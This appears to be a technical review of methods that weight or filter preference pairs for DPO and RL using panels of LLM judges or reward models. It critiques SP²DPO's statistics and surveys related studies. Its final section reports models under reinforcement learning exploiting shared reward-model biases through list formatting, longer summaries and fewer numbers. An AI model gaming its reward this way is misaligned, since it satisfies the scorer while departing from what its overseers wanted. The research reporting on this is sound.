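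On Llama, a run that averaged all three judges under the comparator template scored 30.82%. Random temperatures scored higher, and so did each of the three runs that used one of those judges alone under that template (33.13%, 32.22% and 33.03%). Averaging three reasonable sets of temperatures should not cause such a low score, so it looks like bad luck. If luck can put a run 2.0 points below the mean of those three runs, it could also explain the full ensemble's lead of only 1.6 points over the average single-judge run on Llama.

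He et al. trained with a single seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the pairs, so their results can't show whether an effect is real or due to luck.

### Whether combining helped

The ensemble beat the average run with one judge and one template by 0.30 points on Qwen3 and 1.59 on Llama, and tied with it on Gemma. He and colleagues also tested combining templates and combining judges separately. In seven runs, they took the median over templates for one judge, and the results averaged 0.4 points above the mean of that judge's separate runs. In eight runs, they averaged the judges under one template, and the results were 0.1 points below the mean of the corresponding separate runs. The variance calculation for panels suggests that extra judges should help more than extra templates. These runs show no sign of that, but differences this small can't rule it out.

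He and colleagues emphasise improvements over tuned DPO that came from single judges, not panels. Gemma scored 42.15% when trained with Qwen-Max's scores under the comparator template, 1.07 points above the best DPO run. For Qwen3, the best run scored 7.55%, a lead of 0.10 points. He and colleagues credit this result to Qwen-Max in the main text, but their full list of runs shows that the judge was GPT-5-mini under the learning-signal template.

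The selection of these runs exaggerates the gains. The Gemma comparison is between the best of 16 SP²DPO runs and the best of three DPO runs, and both were chosen using the same benchmark scores that were then reported as results. If all 19 runs had been equally good, with noise of 0.8 points in their scores, the best of 16 would still have beaten the best of three by about 0.7 points on average.

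The two methods also used different training settings on Gemma. DPO combined two small batches for each update and SP²DPO combined four, so DPO made twice as many updates, each based on half as many pairs. This difference could have favored either method.

### The controls a fair test needs

Four kinds of run, with the same optimizer settings, would separate the possible effects:

| Run | What the next row adds |
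|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, with β at the average of the ensemble's temperatures | The effect of varying the temperature |
| The ensemble's temperatures, shuffled among the pairs | The information in one judge's scores |
| One judge's temperatures, rescaled to the ensemble's average and spread | The benefit of combining judges and templates |
| The ensemble's temperatures | |

With noise of 0.8 points, a developer would need about ten runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. The developer should also try the same number of settings for each method, and choose among them using different prompts from those in the final test.

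*ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward models trained on human comparisons, includes a similar control. It ranks pairs by preference strength, using either the raters' own description of a preference as slight or clear, the agreement among four raters, or the time a rater took to answer. The control ranks the pairs at random, so any benefit it brings can't come from information about strength. Response time did poorly. The raters also had to write justifications and rate separate qualities, which may have hidden any connection between quick answers and clear preferences.

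Every AlpacaEval result depends on a language model's preferences, so people should also compare some of the models' answers, a step that He and colleagues leave to future work. In the advertising study by Ai and colleagues, one small judge trained on human answers beat a vote of eight others, which suggests that adding judges is a poor substitute for asking people.

### Keeping the pairs on which scorers agree

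A developer can also use several scorers to decide which pairs to keep, instead of adjusting the loss. *From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) introduces a dataset called Donkey, which contains two GPT-4o answers to each of 10,000 open-ended prompts. The answers are good and differ little. A language model put their average quality at 9.33 and the average gap between them at 1.20, on scales that run up to 10. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, preferred the same answer in 63% of pairs.

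Yin and Shi then trained Gemma-2-2B on different versions of the data. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and subtracts a fixed target margin. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks:

| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.69 | 47.5 | 42.60 |
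| Random labels | 10,000 | 43.01 | 49.7 | 46.36 |
| Skywork's labels | 10,000 | 48.20 | 64.6 | 56.40 |
| ArmoRM's labels | 10,000 | 49.29 | 60.0 | 54.65 |
| Agreed pairs only | 6,000 | 52.21 | 59.5 | 55.86 |
| Skywork's labels | 6,000 | 47.15 | 57.1 | 52.13 |
| ArmoRM's labels | 6,000 | 49.80 | 54.1 | 51.95 |
| Agreed pairs, plus the rest with random labels | 10,000 | 51.23 | 58.0 | 54.62 |

Training on the agreed pairs worked about as well as training on all 10,000 pairs labeled by one reward model, and scored nearly 4 points higher than training on 6,000 pairs labeled that way. Reversing the labels on the agreed pairs lowered the average to 36.62, below the untrained model's score, so the direction of the labels matters.

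Keeping only the pairs on which two reward models agree changes no labels, because either model alone would have labeled those pairs the same way. It improves the data only by removing the disputed pairs, which raises the share of correct labels among the rest. If both models were equally accurate and erred independently, an agreement rate of 63% would mean that each is right on 76% of all pairs, 91% of the pairs where they agree, and half of the pairs where they disagree.

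Three of the runs provide a check on that last figure because they differ only in their labels for the disputed pairs. The average was 54.62 with random labels on those pairs, 54.65 with ArmoRM's and 56.40 with Skywork's. ArmoRM's labels worked about as well as random ones, while Skywork's seem to have helped.

The agreed pairs probably also have larger gaps, which could explain part of their advantage. Comparing them with the 6,000 pairs that a single reward model separates most clearly could test this. Yin and Shi say they used each reward model's rankings to reduce the data to 6,000 pairs, but they don't say whether they picked the pairs at random or by the size of the gap.

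Requiring more scorers to agree made the results worse. The AlpacaEval score fell from 52.21 with two scorers to 50.79 with three and 46.70 with four, but the number of pairs also fell, from 6,300 to 4,000 and 3,000. Skywork's labels alone gave 39.88 with 2,000 pairs and 47.15 with 6,000, and linear interpolation gives about 43.5 for 4,000 pairs and 41.7 for 3,000. The stricter sets scored higher than these estimates at the same sizes, so their pairs were probably good but too few. Giving disputed pairs less weight instead of deleting them might avoid this loss, and Yin and Shi suggest testing it.

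One result counts against panels. Training on the full dataset with labels from a single small language model, Gemma-3-4B, gave an AlpacaEval score of 54.77, higher than training on the agreed pairs. Gemma agreed with Skywork on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. It may detect qualities that reward models miss, or its preferences may resemble those of the benchmark judge. The choice of benchmark judge does affect the results. With Qwen2-72B as the AlpacaEval judge, the model trained on agreed pairs scored higher than the one trained on all of Skywork's labels. When Yin and Shi switched to Llama-3.1-70B, the order reversed, with the agreed pairs at 51.41 and the full set at 52.80.

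A scorer's accuracy does not reliably predict its value for training either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that the same Skywork model beat a language-model judge on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a scorer picks the better response. But in early experiments, data annotated with Skywork's scores produced significantly worse models than data annotated with the judge's, so the developers chose the judge.

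Yin and Shi also found that training on pairs with wide gaps can reduce accuracy in mathematics. When they paired GPT-4o's answers with those of a 1-billion-parameter model, the average gap rose from 1.20 to 5.48. The AlpacaEval score hardly changed (52.40 against 52.20), but accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 16.8%, compared with 21.4% for the small-gap data and 19.6% before training. A method that gives the most influence to large gaps could also reduce mathematics accuracy, and testing on AlpacaEval alone would not reveal this.

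### Merging different kinds of score

Deng and colleagues ran several of the comparisons missing from the SP²DPO experiments. They merged a reward model's gap with a small model's implicit margin and kept the top 10% of pairs by the merged score. They then selected the same number of pairs using each score alone and at random. The pairs came from two sets of responses, the original UltraFeedback set and one written by Llama. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two versions of Llama-3-8B.

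| Training pairs | Original, base model | Original, instruction-tuned | Llama's, base model | Llama's, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |
| Random 10% | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Top 10% by reward model | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Top 10% by implicit margin | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| Top 10% by merged score | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |

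In three of the four columns, training on a random tenth of the data gave results about 5 to 8 points worse than training on all of it, so repetition in the full dataset does not by itself explain why the selected pairs did well.

Merging the two scores beat using the better one alone by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, but it beat using the worse one alone by 2.6 to 3.8. The implicit margin did better on the original responses and the reward model did better on Llama's, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The main benefit of merging here is therefore that it protects against relying on the worse score, much as a panel protects against picking a bad judge.

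The advantage was far larger on a dataset of Reddit summaries. With 2,000 pairs, the merged score gave a win rate of 83.25%, compared with 66.25% for the reward model, 30.75% for the implicit margin and 46.50% for random pairs. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, however, the implicit margin alone did better than the merged score, at 92.25% compared with 90.25%.

These two scores are better suited to merging than the scores of several language-model judges, because they come from different procedures. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between them, so each adds information that the other lacks. Stronger models may gain less from selection. Compared with training on all pairs, selection raised the win rate by 8.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B.

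### Judges as a source of rewards

Errors in combined scores matter more in reinforcement learning, because the judges score new answers throughout training and the model can learn to exploit their mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical and scientific questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, judges scored them against a list of criteria, and training favored the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

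The choice of judge had a large effect. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and training raised this to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used. Averaging two judges' scores worked less well than using the better judge alone. The model scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the mean of the two.

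In one of their two improvements on the mean, Liu and colleagues dropped answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. They gave each one the average reward of its group, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this affected about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

They also weighted judges by confidence. From the probabilities that judge $j$ gives to the scores 1 to 5, they calculated the mean score $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$, then combined the judges:

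$$\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is split evenly between 2 and 4, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined score is 3.67 instead of the unweighted average of 3.5. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, this weighting alone gave 0.330, slightly less than DeepSeek by itself. Weighting and dropping together gave 0.364, the best result.

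GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so a panel that includes it has an advantage there. GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with known answers, avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues used half of the questions to choose the threshold for dropping answers and tested on the other half, with five seeds. Their method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The difference is less than one question out of about 99, so the panel matched the best judge but did not clearly beat it. Single judges ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, so matching the best one is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

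Dropping high-disagreement examples is a harsher version of damping by disagreement. These results make dropping worth trying on preference pairs, for example by giving the 5% with the most disagreement a loss weight of zero.

*EvoLM* (2026) found that training with a panel of judges worked less well than training with one. It compared five ways of combining rewards from five judges, four of them with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The resulting models scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, while a model trained with a single judge scored 69.3%. According to the paper, the judges used their scales differently, so averaging scrambled the order of the answers. If so, standardizing each judge's scores first might have helped. The single judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was also the evaluator, which probably favored the model trained with it.

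### Votes by reward models, and errors they share

Before language-model judges became common, researchers combined reward models in similar ways. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH data, each with the pairs in a different order. They measured each pair's preference strength by averaging the difference between the two responses' rewards across the ten models.

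Unlike SP²DPO's gap, this average can be negative. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models were trained on those pairs' labels. Wang and colleagues checked the result by having GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

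New reward models were then trained on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the weakest fifth of the pairs did worse than chance, but reversing the labels on those pairs made them useful. Models trained on the next fifth learned almost nothing. The strongest tenth was helpful but not the best, because models trained on it alone tended to overfit. The improvement from reversing labels supports asking judges for signed scores.

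In the final test, Wang and colleagues trained chat models using reward models that had been trained with corrected labels, softened labels or target margins. GPT-4 Turbo judged these chat models clearly better than the baseline on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

The ten reward models shared both their training data and their starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of such sharing. They used panels of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. Summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with a panel that shared its initial training and 90.0% with a panel whose members had separate initial training. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean usually did as well as the median or the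 mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum tended to do worse.

Even the more varied panels failed when all their members gave higher scores for the same superficial feature. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers were in list form, compared with 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the model wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning pushes the model towards text unlike the reward models' training data, where the reward models can all make the same mistake, even though they tend to disagree about borderline cases.

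*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a panel of judges with a shared bias grows, the trained model approaches the one that would be best for the biased average reward.

DPO on a fixed dataset leaves less room for this kind of exploitation, because the judges score existing responses once and don't score what the model writes during training. A bias the judges share can still give the wrong pairs too much influence, but the model can't keep producing new text that exploits it.
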